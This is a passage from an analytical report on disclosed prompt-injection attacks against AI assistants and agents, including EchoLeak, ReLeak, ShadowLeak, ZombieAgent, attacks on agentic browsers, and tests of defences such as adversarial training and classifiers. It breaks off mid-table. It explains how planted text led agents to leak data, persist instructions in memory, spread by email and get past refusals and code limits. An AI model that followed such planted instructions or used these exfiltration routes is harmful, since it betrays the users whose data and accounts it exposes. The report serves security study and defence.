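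His other comparison is with a Unix program that runs with its owner's privileges no matter who starts it, so a less privileged program can exploit it. This is the same problem as Hardy's confused deputy, but the new term shows where the confusion occurs. Copilot had already checked permissions and correctly found that the employee could read both the email and her project documents. The violation happened afterwards, among passages already in the context, where no permission system operates.

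The term also suggests a better test for filters to apply. An ordinary injection classifier checks whether a text looks like an attack, so it can miss one written as a polite business request. A filter for scope violations would check whether an outsider's text is causing the model to use inside data, however the text is worded.

But many legitimate tasks also fit this description. If a customer writes to ask when an order will ship, and the date appears only in an internal schedule, the employee handling the request wants her assistant to use both the message and the schedule. Only her consent distinguishes this from a violation, and she will seldom have given it explicitly. It is also hard to establish which passage caused a model to write a particular sentence. Aim Labs says it has developed a guardrail that detects scope violations as they happen, but Ravia gives no test results for it.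 The term describes the failure well, but he has not yet shown that it leads to a defence as effective as the one for the stack.

### ReLeak

Aim Labs later became Cato AI Labs, part of the security company Cato Networks. On 3 December 2026 it published three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). Like EchoLeak, each begins with an unread email that Copilot retrieves when the employee makes an ordinary request, so they also belong to grade (b). Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that Microsoft's injection classifier again failed to stop instructions that resembled legitimate requests.

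The three attacks differ in how the data leaves. In the first (CVE-2026-124115), Copilot puts confidential data into the address of a picture in its answer. The browser automatically loads the picture through Bing, which passes the request to the attacker's server. SearchLeak had used a similar route but needed at least one click (Antipov, 2026, *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*).

In the second attack (CVE-2026-124132), Copilot creates a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with confidential data in its address, and saves the file to OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's storage services. Microsoft's background processes then examine the new file and fetch the link. Pravda.ru's *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты* reports that in Cato's tests the requests reached the attacker between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, although the user had not opened the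 file. A content security policy could not have stopped these requests, because it governs a browser and they came from Microsoft's servers. The user was even less likely to notice than in EchoLeak, where she might have seen a broken image.

In the third attack (CVE-2026-78501), Copilot uses its code interpreter, which lets it write and run small programs, to send data straight to the attacker. The interpreter runs in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. Microsoft stated in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave the sandbox, but Cato's researchers showed that this was wrong by getting data out. Isolation is in principle a stronger control than a classifier because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack, but customers usually have to trust the vendor's claim that a sandbox has no network access.

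Antipov reports that the sandbox flaw first received a severity score of 7.4 and later 8.6. He gives no reason for the revision, but a change to the entry for user interaction could explain it. For a flaw whose only effect is to expose confidential data beyond the vulnerable component, the version 3.1 formula gives 7.4 if user interaction is "Required" and 8.6 if it is "None", assuming the attack is otherwise easy to carry out over a network. Other changes could produce the same two scores. Antipov could not confirm public scores for the other two flaws.

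Cato reported the flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026, and Microsoft released fixes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. The published accounts do not clearly match each fix to an attack, so the delays can only be given as ranges. The first fix came 28 to 50 days after Cato reported the flaw, and the last came 87 to 109 days after. Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks when it published.

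A real theft might have been hard to find. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), an article on a Portuguese-language site about forensic investigation, suggests checking outside emails, pictures in Copilot's answers, Copilot's searches and browser requests to outside domains. The browser requests would probably reveal little, because in the first attack the employee's browser contacted Bing, a Microsoft service, and in the second the request never came from her computer. The record of which emails Copilot retrieved looks more useful, if the organisation has kept it.

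### Which steps Microsoft repaired

In 2023, Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported a data leak through pictures in Bing Chat. According to the blog's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Microsoft was the first vendor to acknowledge and address the problem, and other makers of assistants followed. In 2025, EchoLeak got data out through a picture by way of Teams. In 2026, SearchLeak and the first ReLeak attack did so by way of Bing, which was already on the list of approved addresses that Ravia published with EchoLeak.

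Public accounts of the EchoLeak repair are incomplete. Reddy and Gujral mention changes that remove certain links and embedded pictures from outside content before Copilot processes it. They also refer to reports of new options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications in some contexts. Microsoft had blocked particular ways of using picture loading in an attack, but in mid-2026 Copilot could still write an answer that made the browser load a picture from an address the model had composed.

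Copilot also still took the earlier steps: it retrieved an outsider's email alongside internal documents, put both into one context, and sometimes treated the email as part of its task. Antipov writes that this was possible despite later changes to the protections. If the arguments in the previous section are right, no fix to the model could have completely prevented this.

Rehberger thinks it makes sense to concentrate on stopping data from leaving, because he regards external communication as the only condition in Willison's lethal trifecta that vendors can realistically restrict in such a product. Few businesses would buy an assistant that could read neither mail nor internal files, but most people would hardly miss images from unfamiliar servers.

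Closing the ways out is difficult because new features add more of them. The second ReLeak attack needed an assistant that could create and save files, and the third needed one that could run code. Blocking all external images would have stopped EchoLeak and the first ReLeak attack, but not the second or third. An organisation that relies on closing the ways out therefore has to repeat the work whenever the vendor adds a tool, and it will often depend on the vendor to say what the tool can reach.

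Reddy and Gujral suggest intervening earlier instead, by having an assistant answer from internal sources by default and use outside material only when the user explicitly asks for it. If Copilot had never used outsiders' emails in answers about internal projects, EchoLeak would have failed, and so would all three ReLeak attacks in the same situation. But the employee may need outside emails for her answer, which is also a problem for Bhatt and colleagues' rule. If she asked for them, the assistant could still retrieve the stranger's email.

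Reddy and Gujral also provide a table of which defences should stop which attack steps, but it is weak evidence. They call the table theoretical and say in their limitations section that they ran no experiments, yet they refer to "our tests" in the accompanying text. They propose using internal sources by default and write that such a rule would defeat EchoLeak by design, but their table lists it as failing to prevent zero-click theft. The table also lists a strict content security policy as sufficient to prevent zero-click theft, which may be true of EchoLeak but not of two of the three ReLeak attacks.

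Microsoft's repairs still helped, because an attacker who wanted to repeat EchoLeak after May 2025 had to find another way to get data out, which takes skill and time. Cato's researchers reduced that effort by directing AI agents to generate test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Antipov gives no figure for the time saved. Microsoft could test its products in the same way before release, so the method doesn't obviously favour attackers. But with such agents available, it is risky to assume that a complicated chain of flaws will stay undiscovered because finding it is tedious.

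### Shared documents and calendar invitations

Google's assistant, Gemini, had similar weaknesses. In June 2025, the month Microsoft published EchoLeak, Noma Security found a flaw in Gemini Enterprise, Google's set of AI tools for businesses, and reported it to Google the same day. Noma disclosed it publicly in December as GeminiJack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, the flaw also affected Vertex AI Search, a Google service for building search and recommendation tools.

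In the GeminiJack attack, the attacker could plant instructions in a shared document, an email or a calendar invitation. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* states that the attack needed no user interaction. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* specifies that it began automatically when the target ran a routine search, which makes it grade (b), like EchoLeak. Google has since fixed the flaw. SC Media describes the theft of emails, calendars and documents as possible, not as something that happened.

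GeminiJack is useful evidence mainly because it involves a different company's product. Noma called the flaw an architectural weakness, and as a security company it has an obvious interest in saying so. But Microsoft and Google built their assistants separately, and in both products text from an outsider could steer an answer that drew on internal data. A design that puts all retrieved material into one context would explain both cases, while a mistake by one team of programmers would not.

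Calendars give attackers an easier way to put text into an assistant's context. In 2025, Ben Nassi and colleagues showed in *Invitation Is All You Need* that an invitation could carry instructions to Gemini. Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack* describes an attack of this kind with the instructions in the event's title. Gemini brings the event's text into its context when the user asks about today's calendar. The researchers showed that they could steal emails and control smart-home devices. Controlling the devices requires no exfiltration channel. Google says it has fixed the flaw.

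In January 2026 another company, Miggo Security, published a second attack through calendar invitations. This time the instructions were in the event's description (SiliconANGLE, *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data*, 2026). According to Gülen's *Google patches critical Gemini flaw that turned invites into attack vectors* (2026), the attack started when the victim asked Gemini about her schedule, which made the assistant load all the relevant events.

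A malicious email has to be selected from among thousands of other passages to enter the context. With a calendar invitation, the attacker chooses the date, and a question about that day is likely to retrieve the event even if its text doesn't resemble the question. The chance of retrieval, r in the previous section's formula, could then be close to 1 for each such question. The attack is still grade (b), but many people ask about their day every morning, so the attacker may not have to wait long.

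The instructions made Gemini create a calendar event with a summary of the user's private meetings in the description, where the attacker could read it. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that this bypassed Calendar's privacy controls. Those controls determined who could see the original meetings, but Gemini had permission to read them on the user's behalf and summarized them in a less private event.

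Most of the controls that Aim Labs had to defeat in Copilot would not have stopped this attack, because the data did not have to pass through a link or a picture. Creating events is also a normal function of a calendar assistant, so a useful control would have to compare the people who can see the new event with those who could see the meetings it describes, much as Bhatt and colleagues propose for documents. Google had mitigated the flaw by the time Miggo published it. Like the earlier invitation attack, it is publicly known only as a researchers' demonstration.

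### Copirate 365

Rehberger's own attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Copirate 365, requires the victim to do somewhat more. In his main demonstration, an attacker shares a malicious Word document with the victim, who opens it and types a greeting to Copilot. Hidden instructions in the document make Copilot search the victim's mailbox for a particular email and send its contents to an outside server.

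Rehberger calls this zero-click because the user does nothing except use Copilot normally. Under the grades used here it is closest to (c), since the user has to open the attacker's document. A careful user could refuse a document from a stranger, but would have less reason to refuse one that appeared to come from a colleague. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) reproduces the vulnerability record, which gives a score of 5.3. The score is low because Microsoft listed user interaction as "Required" and rated the attack's complexity as high. With low complexity and everything else unchanged, it would have been 6.5, the same as Microsoft's score for SearchLeak.

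The data left through a feature that Rehberger first noticed in the autumn of 2025. Copilot could display a small web page inside the conversation, which could load material from other servers. Microsoft had removed ordinary pictures from these pages, but style instructions, which control a page's appearance, could still request outside material, including fonts. The content security policy was more permissive about fonts than about pictures.

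As a second safeguard, Copilot showed the page's code by default, and the user had to switch to the preview before her browser loaded anything. But Copilot could also open the preview itself, and it did when the planted text included an instruction to do so. A setting that the model can change offers little protection against someone who is already steering the model. The source reference that was missing in EchoLeak was a similar safeguard, because it also depended on the model behaving as intended.

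Rehberger found that the content security policy varied with the program Copilot was running in. Some versions allowed addresses from Microsoft's test environments, and a few of the entries appeared to contain employees' names. He concluded that such lists of allowed addresses were unlikely to be a reliable defence for Copilot. He prefers a measure he attributes to Google and OpenAI, whose assistants automatically load only addresses already in a public search index. An address into which a model has just copied a stolen password is unlikely to be in any index. The measure limits large-scale theft, but Rehberger notes that an attacker could still leak small amounts of data.

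He also combined the leak with Copilot's long-term memory, which stores facts about a user for later conversations. The victim uploads a file, which makes this version grade (d), asks for a summary and answers a harmless question at the end of it. Her reply triggers an instruction to store a false memory, which makes Copilot send the attacker any password she mentions in later conversations. This continues until someone removes the memory, even if she is careful after that one unlucky upload.

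Rehberger reported the first flaws on 16 October 2025. Microsoft said on 6 December that it had fixed the memory attack, but it did not finish closing the leak through fonts until 5 March 2026, 140 days after the first report. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) lists Microsoft's exploitation status for the flaw as "Not Exploited". As with ReLeak, it is hard to know how much an investigation could have found. Rehberger quotes Microsoft's documentation from April 2026 as saying that changes to Copilot's memory leave no entries in the audit log, which a company's security staff would normally search. A user's best chance of noticing was a line in small type under her own message, saying that Copilot had updated its memory.

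## Disclosed attacks on agents that browse, remember and act

In most of the attacks on Copilot and Gemini, the assistant only produced text, and the data leaked when other software displayed or stored that text. An agent with a browsing tool can open the attacker's web address itself. Some agents also keep notes between conversations, and some work in a browser where the user is already logged in to email, shopping and messaging services. The cases below exploit these abilities and differ widely in what an attentive user could have noticed.

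### Browsing from the vendor's servers

In ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, an agent spends five to 30 minutes gathering material and then writes a report. Users can let it read their Gmail as well as the web. *ShadowLeak*, published by the security company Radware in September 2025, describes an attack on the agent when it has access to both.

The attacker sends an email containing instructions that a human reader may not be able to see. Later, the user asks the agent to research the day's emails about a new employee. The agent reads the attacker's email along with a genuine one from the personnel department, then puts the employee's name and home address into a URL and opens it. The user's request is ordinary, so this attack is grade (b).

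In ShadowLeak, the request to the attacker's server came from OpenAI's computers, so the stolen data never crossed the victim's device or her employer's network on its way out. Radware calls the leak "nearly impossible to detect by the impacted organization", and only OpenAI was well placed to detect it. In EchoLeak, the victim's browser fetched a picture, so her employer could in principle have found the request in its own records.

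OpenAI's controls stopped the early attempts. The agent refused a plain instruction to send personal details to an outside address, and refused again when the email presented this as the user's wish. At one stage it searched the web for the suspicious address instead of opening it. Later versions of the email worked some of the time. The last obstacle was the agent's refusal to put readable personal details into a web address. This check examined the finished request, but by then the model had already encoded the details, following the email's instructions. Radware reports a 100% success rate for the final version "in repeated tests", without saying how many.

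Another control, OpenAI's restriction on the addresses from which ChatGPT's answers could load images, covered only one route by which data could leave. Radware found no comparable restriction on the addresses the agent could open.

Radware says the user had no visual cue. This may be slightly overstated, because ChatGPT displayed parts of the agent's reasoning and Radware's researchers used them to improve their email. If ordinary users had the same display, someone reading it closely might have noticed an odd step. But people use Deep Research so that they don't have to follow half an hour of searching.

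Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, and acknowledged it on 3 September.

### Instructions that stay and spread

OpenAI also barred ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so the agent could open an address only exactly as it had received it. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way around this rule, which Radware reported to OpenAI on 26 September 2025, less than two months after the ShadowLeak repair. The agent could still choose among several addresses that the attacker had supplied, and a series of choices can carry information. Rehberger accepted a similar limitation in the measure he prefers for Copilot.

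The basic version of ZombieAgent is another grade (b) attack. It begins when the user asks ChatGPT to do something with her Gmail, and Radware says the data leaves before she sees any content.

A second version uses ChatGPT's memory, which is on by default, to make the theft permanent. OpenAI had foreseen some of the danger and prevented ChatGPT from using its memory in a conversation where it had already used a connector, and from opening an attacker's address that came from memory. But ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use a connector afterwards. Radware prepared a file that made ChatGPT store a standing instruction to fetch the attacker's email and act on it. ChatGPT then carried out the theft before it answered each message, even in new conversations.

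The user has to give ChatGPT the file, so this version is grade (d), like Rehberger's memory attack on Copilot. She could refuse the file, or later find the false entries among her saved memories if she thought to look. But one mistake is enough, and being careful in later conversations would not help. Radware also showed that an attacker could alter the medical history ChatGPT had stored, causing it to give harmful advice.

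Memory can also hide where an instruction came from. In 2026 a team at the University of Washington studied seven browsers with built-in agents and found that some agents mixed information from different websites in memory, probably because they were revising and compressing their memories. An agent might treat an instruction on a forum page as untrusted when it first reads it, but follow it later if its memory no longer records the source.

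In another version of ZombieAgent, the email makes ChatGPT collect addresses from the inbox and pass them to the attacker's server, which sends the same email to each address. The attack therefore spreads only while that server is running.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, had already demonstrated an attack that spreads without such a server. They called it Morris II, after a program that spread across the early internet in 1988. They wrote a message that made an email assistant copy the message into the emails it sent, so that the recipients' assistants received it and could do the same. The affected assistants leaked personal data and sent spam. They ran these experiments on assistants they had built from existing language models, so the results showed that the mechanism worked, but not that any product on sale would spread the message.

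Such an attack grows only if each victim produces, on average, more than one new victim. If each mailbox yields m new addresses, a fraction q of their owners use a vulnerable assistant, and the attack succeeds against a fraction p of those, the average is m × q × p. Suppose that q is 10% and that p is 9.5%, the figure from the earlier invented example of an employee who makes 50 requests. With 50 new addresses from each mailbox, each victim produces about 0.5 new victims, and the attack dies out. With 200 addresses, each victim produces 1.9, and the attack spreads until it runs out of new addresses. Radware does not estimate m, q or p.

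Radware reported the attack through the company Bugcrowd, which reproduced it by 30 September. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December 2025, 81 days after the first report.

### Browsing under the user's name

Since 1995, web browsers have enforced the same-origin policy, which keeps a page from one website from reading or acting on another site that the user has open. It protects a bank account open in one tab from a dubious page in another. An agentic browser, which has an agent that can click and type for the user, weakens this protection. The agent can act as the user in every tab, so text on one site can lead it to do something on another. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy. The request passes the second site's check because it comes from a logged-in customer's browser.

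On 3 March, Zenity (2026) announced a group of attacks on such browsers called PleaseFix. The company attributes them to "intent collision", in which the agent merges the user's request and the attacker's instructions into one plan. Intent collision is a form of indirect prompt injection, but the term helps explain why the agent detects no conflict. The agent treats the attacker's steps as part of the user's task.

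The main case in March was an attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser. The attacker sends a calendar invitation, and when the user asks the agent to accept it, hidden instructions lead the agent to the attacker's website and then to files on the user's computer. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* adds that the attack could take over the user's account with the password manager 1Password if its browser extension was unlocked. Under the definition used here, this is a one-click attack because the user directs the agent to the attacker's invitation, though Zenity calls it zero-click. The user could decline an invitation from a stranger, but after accepting it she might see no further sign of trouble. Zenity Labs, the company's research group, reports that one variant ran entirely in the background without a warning.

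Perplexity rated the flaw critical and changed the browser's code to block the agent from accessing local files. This block didn't rely on the model's judgement, though a restriction in code only stops the routes it lists. Zenity confirmed the fix on 13 February 2026, nearly four months after reporting the flaw. In its overview, Zenity also reports getting past the block twice, but doesn't say whether this happened before or after it confirmed the fix.

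In August 2026 Zenity presented further attacks at Black Hat, a security conference. *Grand Theft Atlas* describes attacks on OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, which Zenity Labs considered the best protected browser it had tested. In one, the user asks Atlas to sign her up for a newsletter mentioned in a thread on X. A comment planted there by the attacker sends Atlas to the attacker's website, which directs it to WhatsApp, where it sends a fraudulent message to all her contacts. In another, Atlas puts goods into the user's Amazon cart and changes the delivery address to the attacker's. Both attacks are grade (c), but the user would have had little reason to be wary of a popular thread.

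Four of Atlas's controls relied on a model's or classifier's judgement. They assessed whether a page looked malicious, whether its text contained injected instructions, and whether the user wanted to act on a sensitive site, and they instructed the agent to ask the user before sending a message. Zenity got past all four. The fifth, a limit in code, stopped the agent from pressing the final purchase button, and the researchers could not break it in a couple of days of trying. Instead, they had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did. The limit covered only one button, and Amazon had meanwhile added another way to buy. OpenAI could hardly have covered every such route in advance, since other companies control the websites.

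These attacks left more for the user to see than ShadowLeak did. Atlas displayed a ribbon while it worked, which turned from blue to red when the agent reached WhatsApp and stayed red while it sent the messages. But the browser did not explain the colour, and a user who has delegated a newsletter sign-up may well be looking at something else. Afterwards she could have found the messages in her own chats and the purchase, a tablet, among her orders, though Rufus described it as an Xbox.

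Zenity reported the attacks to OpenAI on 11 January 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged the risk on 17 February. According to Zenity Labs, "There is no patch", because the agent's whole purpose is to read content and act on it. In The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?*, an OpenAI spokesperson says the company deployed an update earlier in the year to address the issue. OpenAI planned to retire Atlas on 9 August and said the protections extended to the browsing functions of its new ChatGPT app. Zenity's and OpenAI's statements may both be true, since an update could block the demonstrated attacks without preventing others of the same kind. Zenity does not report retesting the attacks after the update.

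Zenity's other main demonstration in August targeted Claude in Chrome, an Anthropic extension that lets its model Claude operate the user's browser. In Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, the victim asks for a summary of her latest emails, one of which comes from the attacker. The agent runs the attacker's code in her browser, which copies her inbox, and she still gets her summary. The researchers also took over her Slack, X and Claude accounts using sign-in codes sent to her by email. This attack is grade (b), like the scene with the unread email, but far more is at stake.

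The extension had a mode that asks for the user's approval before acting, but the tool that ran the code did not need it. Another version of the attack, which shared all her Google Drive files with the attacker, did require her to approve a plan. The plan mentioned Drive, but it looked like a reasonable way to do what she had asked. The one clear warning she might have received was an email with a Slack code she had not requested, which many people recognise as a sign of trouble. The attacker's code was also checking for that email.

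Anthropic closed Zenity's first report as "Informative" on 27 January 2026 and told Zenity that the second was not eligible for its disclosure programme. Zenity says the weaknesses persist. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* also describes both the Atlas and Claude findings as unpatched.

Zenity's claim that this class of attack has no simple patch holds if a patch means a repair that takes nothing away from the product. Perplexity's block and OpenAI's purchase limit show that a vendor can remove an agent's capability or make it harder to reach, but keeping the capability while removing the danger is much harder. The University of Washington study supports Zenity, and its researchers do not sell protection for browsers. Four of the seven browsers they studied gave attackers possible ways around the same-origin policy. The team carried out a working attack on Atlas, in which one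 website stole information from another, and found suitable conditions for similar attacks in Comet, Claude in Chrome and Google's Chrome with Gemini. The least risky browser, Firefox AI Mode, also had the most limited capabilities. The researchers saw no clear way to solve the problem while keeping the capabilities.

Perplexity and OpenAI declined the university's report, Anthropic and Firefox did not respond, and the team said it had good exchanges with Google, Microsoft and Brave. Microsoft funded part of the research through gifts.

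### A website the extension should not have trusted

Claude in Chrome had also contained an ordinary programming error, which Anthropic could correct completely. *ShadowPrompt*, published by the security company Koi in March 2026, explains that the extension accepted requests for Claude from web pages so that Anthropic's site could run an introductory demonstration. It accepted them from any address within claude.ai, including one that hosted a CAPTCHA (a test for telling people from programs) from another company, Arkose Labs. An old version of the CAPTCHA was still online and had a flaw that let other websites run code in it. An attacker's page could load this version invisibly and use it to send orders to Claude. The user only had to visit the page, which makes the attack grade (c).

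In this attack, the order reached Claude through a channel that the extension treated as the user's own, so even a model that could perfectly separate commands from content would have followed it. Better training would have helped only by teaching the model to refuse the order as harmful in itself.

A user with Claude's side panel open might have noticed a request she had not typed. Koi writes that the victim "sees nothing", but by its own account the request appeared in the panel as if she had made it. By then Claude would have been carrying it out, possibly in a background tab. She also could not easily have avoided the page. Franziska Roesner, one of the leaders of the University of Washington study, says browsers had become secure enough for people to visit almost any website safely. The extension, which had more than three million users, removed that protection.

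Koi reported the flaw on 26 December 2025. Anthropic confirmed it the next day and on 15 January released a version that accepted requests only from its exact main address. Arkose Labs fixed the CAPTCHA on 19 February.

Zenity's first report on the same extension reached Anthropic one day after Koi's. Anthropic fixed the flaw Koi had found within three weeks but treated Zenity's report as informational. Zenity does not give Anthropic's reasons, but one may have been that Koi had found a faulty check that a programmer could correct, while Zenity had shown what can follow from a weakness of all language models. Either attack could give an attacker access to the victim's mailbox.

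### Link previews in messaging apps

Many people give their agents tasks through messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram, which often show link previews. If planted instructions make an agent write a link with private data in the address, the app sends that data to the attacker when it fetches the preview, so an attack that would have needed a click becomes zero-click.

Willison (2024) described this danger in August 2024 and passed on a remedy from Rehberger, who had noted that a program posting messages to Slack can switch off previews for its own links. In February 2026, PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reported that OpenClaw, a popular agent, was still exposed in its default Telegram configuration. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* also lists Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio (Microsoft's tool for building agents)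 among the platforms at risk.

The user sees a message with a link, and perhaps a preview. Security training would correctly tell her not to click, but the data has already leaked by then. The only useful precaution is to change the setting beforehand.

PromptArmor gives the setting that turns off previews for OpenClaw on Telegram, but reports no response from the makers of the agent or the apps. It holds both groups responsible, because an app has to offer the setting and an agent's developer has to use it. This split responsibility may help explain why a default configuration in 2026 still lacked a remedy from 2024. PromptArmor also ran a public website where people could test their own combinations of agent and app. Volunteers chose what to test, so the results cannot measure what share of combinations leak.

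### Agents that start when a message arrives

All the attacks above require a user to ask for something or open a page. In grade (a), the strictest kind of zero-click attack, the attacker's message starts the agent. Companies use agents that run on incoming messages to sort support requests, for example, and the agent may finish before any employee looks at the message.

*A Copilot Studio Story 2* (2025) describes Zenity's attack on a customer-service agent it had built in Copilot Studio, modelled on one that Microsoft had publicised. The agent ran whenever an email arrived at a support address, and it used company records to work out which employee should handle the request. By emailing that address, Zenity got the agent to send back its customer list and records from a connected sales database. The data was invented, but the agent ran on a product that Microsoft was selling. Microsoft fixed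 the flaw that allowed the attack.

No user was present to notice anything, and employees could at best have found the agent's replies in its records afterwards. The company's important decisions came much earlier, when somebody chose which records the agent could read and whom it could write to. Under the rule Bhatt and colleagues propose, a stranger who emailed the support address could have received only what strangers were permitted to read.

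These agents also give the attacker more control over the odds of success. In the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − r × o)^n, r was the chance that retrieval would select the email, and n was the number of requests the employee made. Here the email itself is the task, so r is 1, and n is the number of emails the attacker chooses to send. If each email has a 10% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 20 emails succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, but if the agent replies, the attacker can learn from its answers.

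### How much the disclosed cases prove

One working attack is enough to show that a finished product can be attacked. The disclosed cases cover assistants from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity, and the vendors or their agents often confirmed them. For example, Bugcrowd reproduced ZombieAgent, and Perplexity rated the Comet flaw critical and worked with Zenity to fix it. Together, the cases leave no reasonable doubt that text written by strangers has made real assistants leak data or act against their users.

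It is harder to estimate from these reports how likely such attacks are to succeed, because most of them come from companies that sell protection. Radware uses its two articles to invite readers to try its product for securing agents, and Koi's report and Zenity's overview of PleaseFix both end with an offer of a demonstration. The companies therefore have a reason to choose the most alarming examples and to use the word "zero-click" loosely, as Zenity did for the Comet invitation.

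Researchers also seldom publish when they fail to break into an assistant, so the published cases don't show how many attempts failed or how many products withstood them. Radware's account of its early failures with ShadowLeak is a useful exception because it shows that OpenAI's controls stopped simple attacks.

Radware's "100%" success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If an attack succeeds in all of n independent tests, the true success rate could, at the usual 95% confidence level, be as low as 0.05^(1/n). This is about 55% for five tests, 74% for ten and 94% for 50. The reported figure could therefore describe an attack that nearly always works or one that fails a quarter of the time. The researchers also made success more likely by placing an email with personal details in the mailbox and using an example in which the user asked the agent to check every source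 about the new employee. The success rate doesn't account for how likely a real user is to make a suitable request.

Most of the flaws no longer exist in the form the reports describe. Researchers commonly give vendors time to fix a flaw before publishing, which protects users but means that outsiders learn about a version of the product that has since changed. The delay also limits what users can do to protect themselves. People exposed to ZombieAgent had no public warning during the 81 days before it was fixed.

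Repeated disclosures may still offer some evidence about how well repairs work. ZombieAgent defeated a restriction that OpenAI had introduced against earlier attacks, and Zenity got past Perplexity's block on local files. But these examples suffer from the same selection bias, because a repair that works does not give anyone a new attack to publish. Measuring how often defences work would require running the same attacks many times against several assistants and recording the failed attacks as well as the successful ones.

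## Controlled tests of models and filters

Researchers build a test assistant with an invented mailbox, calendar or bank account and attack it hundreds of times, so that they can count failed attacks as well as successful ones. AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, is an early example, and later tests use much the same design. It combines 97 legitimate tasks, such as managing email or booking travel, with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases.

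### How a test works

In such a test, the user might ask the agent what time a meeting starts. The agent searches the invented mailbox and reads several emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward a security code to an outside address. When the agent has finished, a program checks whether the code left the mailbox and whether the user got the right time. A program is safer for this check than another language model, because an attacker can't manipulate it with planted text.

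The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent carried out the planted instruction. The test also needs a score for the legitimate task, since an agent can resist every attack by doing nothing. Suppose over 100 attempts agent A finishes 80 tasks and obeys the attacker five times, while agent B finishes 30 tasks and never obeys. Agent B has the lower attack success rate but is much less useful. AgentDojo also runs the tasks without any attack, which shows how much a defence interferes with ordinary work.

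Testers count successes per attempt or per scenario. If they make ten attempts in each of ten scenarios, and one attempt succeeds in each of four scenarios, the rate is 4% per attempt but 40% per scenario. The per-scenario rate better reflects the threat from a patient attacker with a single target, while the per-attempt rate helps a vendor estimate how many of a million planted emails will work.

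### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

One defence is adversarial training of the model itself. An automated attacker plants instructions in simulated emails, web pages or search results, which the model reads while trying to complete a user's task. Training rewards the model for finishing the task and penalises it for obeying the planted instructions. Developers then look for new attacks that work on the improved model and repeat the process.

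OpenAI calls its automated attacker GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes how the company tested the model, reports that the share of indirect injections that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about one-eighteenth of the earlier rate. The company has retired two older injection tests, including one for connectors, because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them.

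GPT-Red is used both to train the model and to test it, so part of the improvement may come from familiarity with one attacker's methods. To guard against this in its tests of jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get around a model's refusals, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had not been used in training. The description of the injection tests mentions no such precaution.

In a separate OpenAI test, an agent with a browsing task finds a simulated message board containing instructions to do improper things, such as disclosing private information. Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both found the board in at least 97.5% of runs. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions 52% of the time. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so Sol's 52% is weak evidence of how it behaves in normal use. Astra engaged in 27% of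 runs but took none of the improper actions, which suggests that a model can learn not to treat a stranger's text as a command. David C, who doubts that anyone can rely on a model to do this, could fairly answer that a test with one message board doesn't guarantee it.

### Screening content with a classifier

The other common defence is a separate classifier that scores each piece of text and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text, and this drawback is easy to underestimate because attacks are rare.

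Suppose 100 of a million emails contain planted instructions, and a classifier catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 95 attacks and 9,999 legitimate emails, so only about one flagged email in 106 would be an attack. An assistant that ignored every flagged email would soon annoy its users. Vendors therefore have a reason to choose a lenient threshold, which helps an attacker whose email looks like ordinary business, as the one in EchoLeak did.

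Classifiers can also check an agent's actions before it takes them. Anthropic combines both kinds of classifier in what it calls auto mode, for products that use its browser connectors. One layer, which it calls probes, inspects the material that tools bring in, and the other blocks potentially dangerous actions. Anthropic states that the two layers fail independently. If each layer missed one attack in ten and the misses were unrelated, one attack in 100 would get past both.

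Placing the layers at different points makes it more plausible that their misses are independent, but doesn't guarantee it. A planted request that resembles normal work when it enters the system may well lead to an action that also looks normal, as the plan involving Google Drive did in one of Zenity's attacks on Claude in Chrome.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes similar layers at Microsoft, which marks untrusted text (a technique called spotlighting) and also uses a screening service called Prompt Shields.

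### Results for 2026 models

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 has the most detailed figures. Two of the tests used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. Professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, wrote the attacks for browsing. The table gives the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking, Anthropic's term for reasoning at length before acting.

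| Surface | Scenarios | Attempts in each | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | 40 | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
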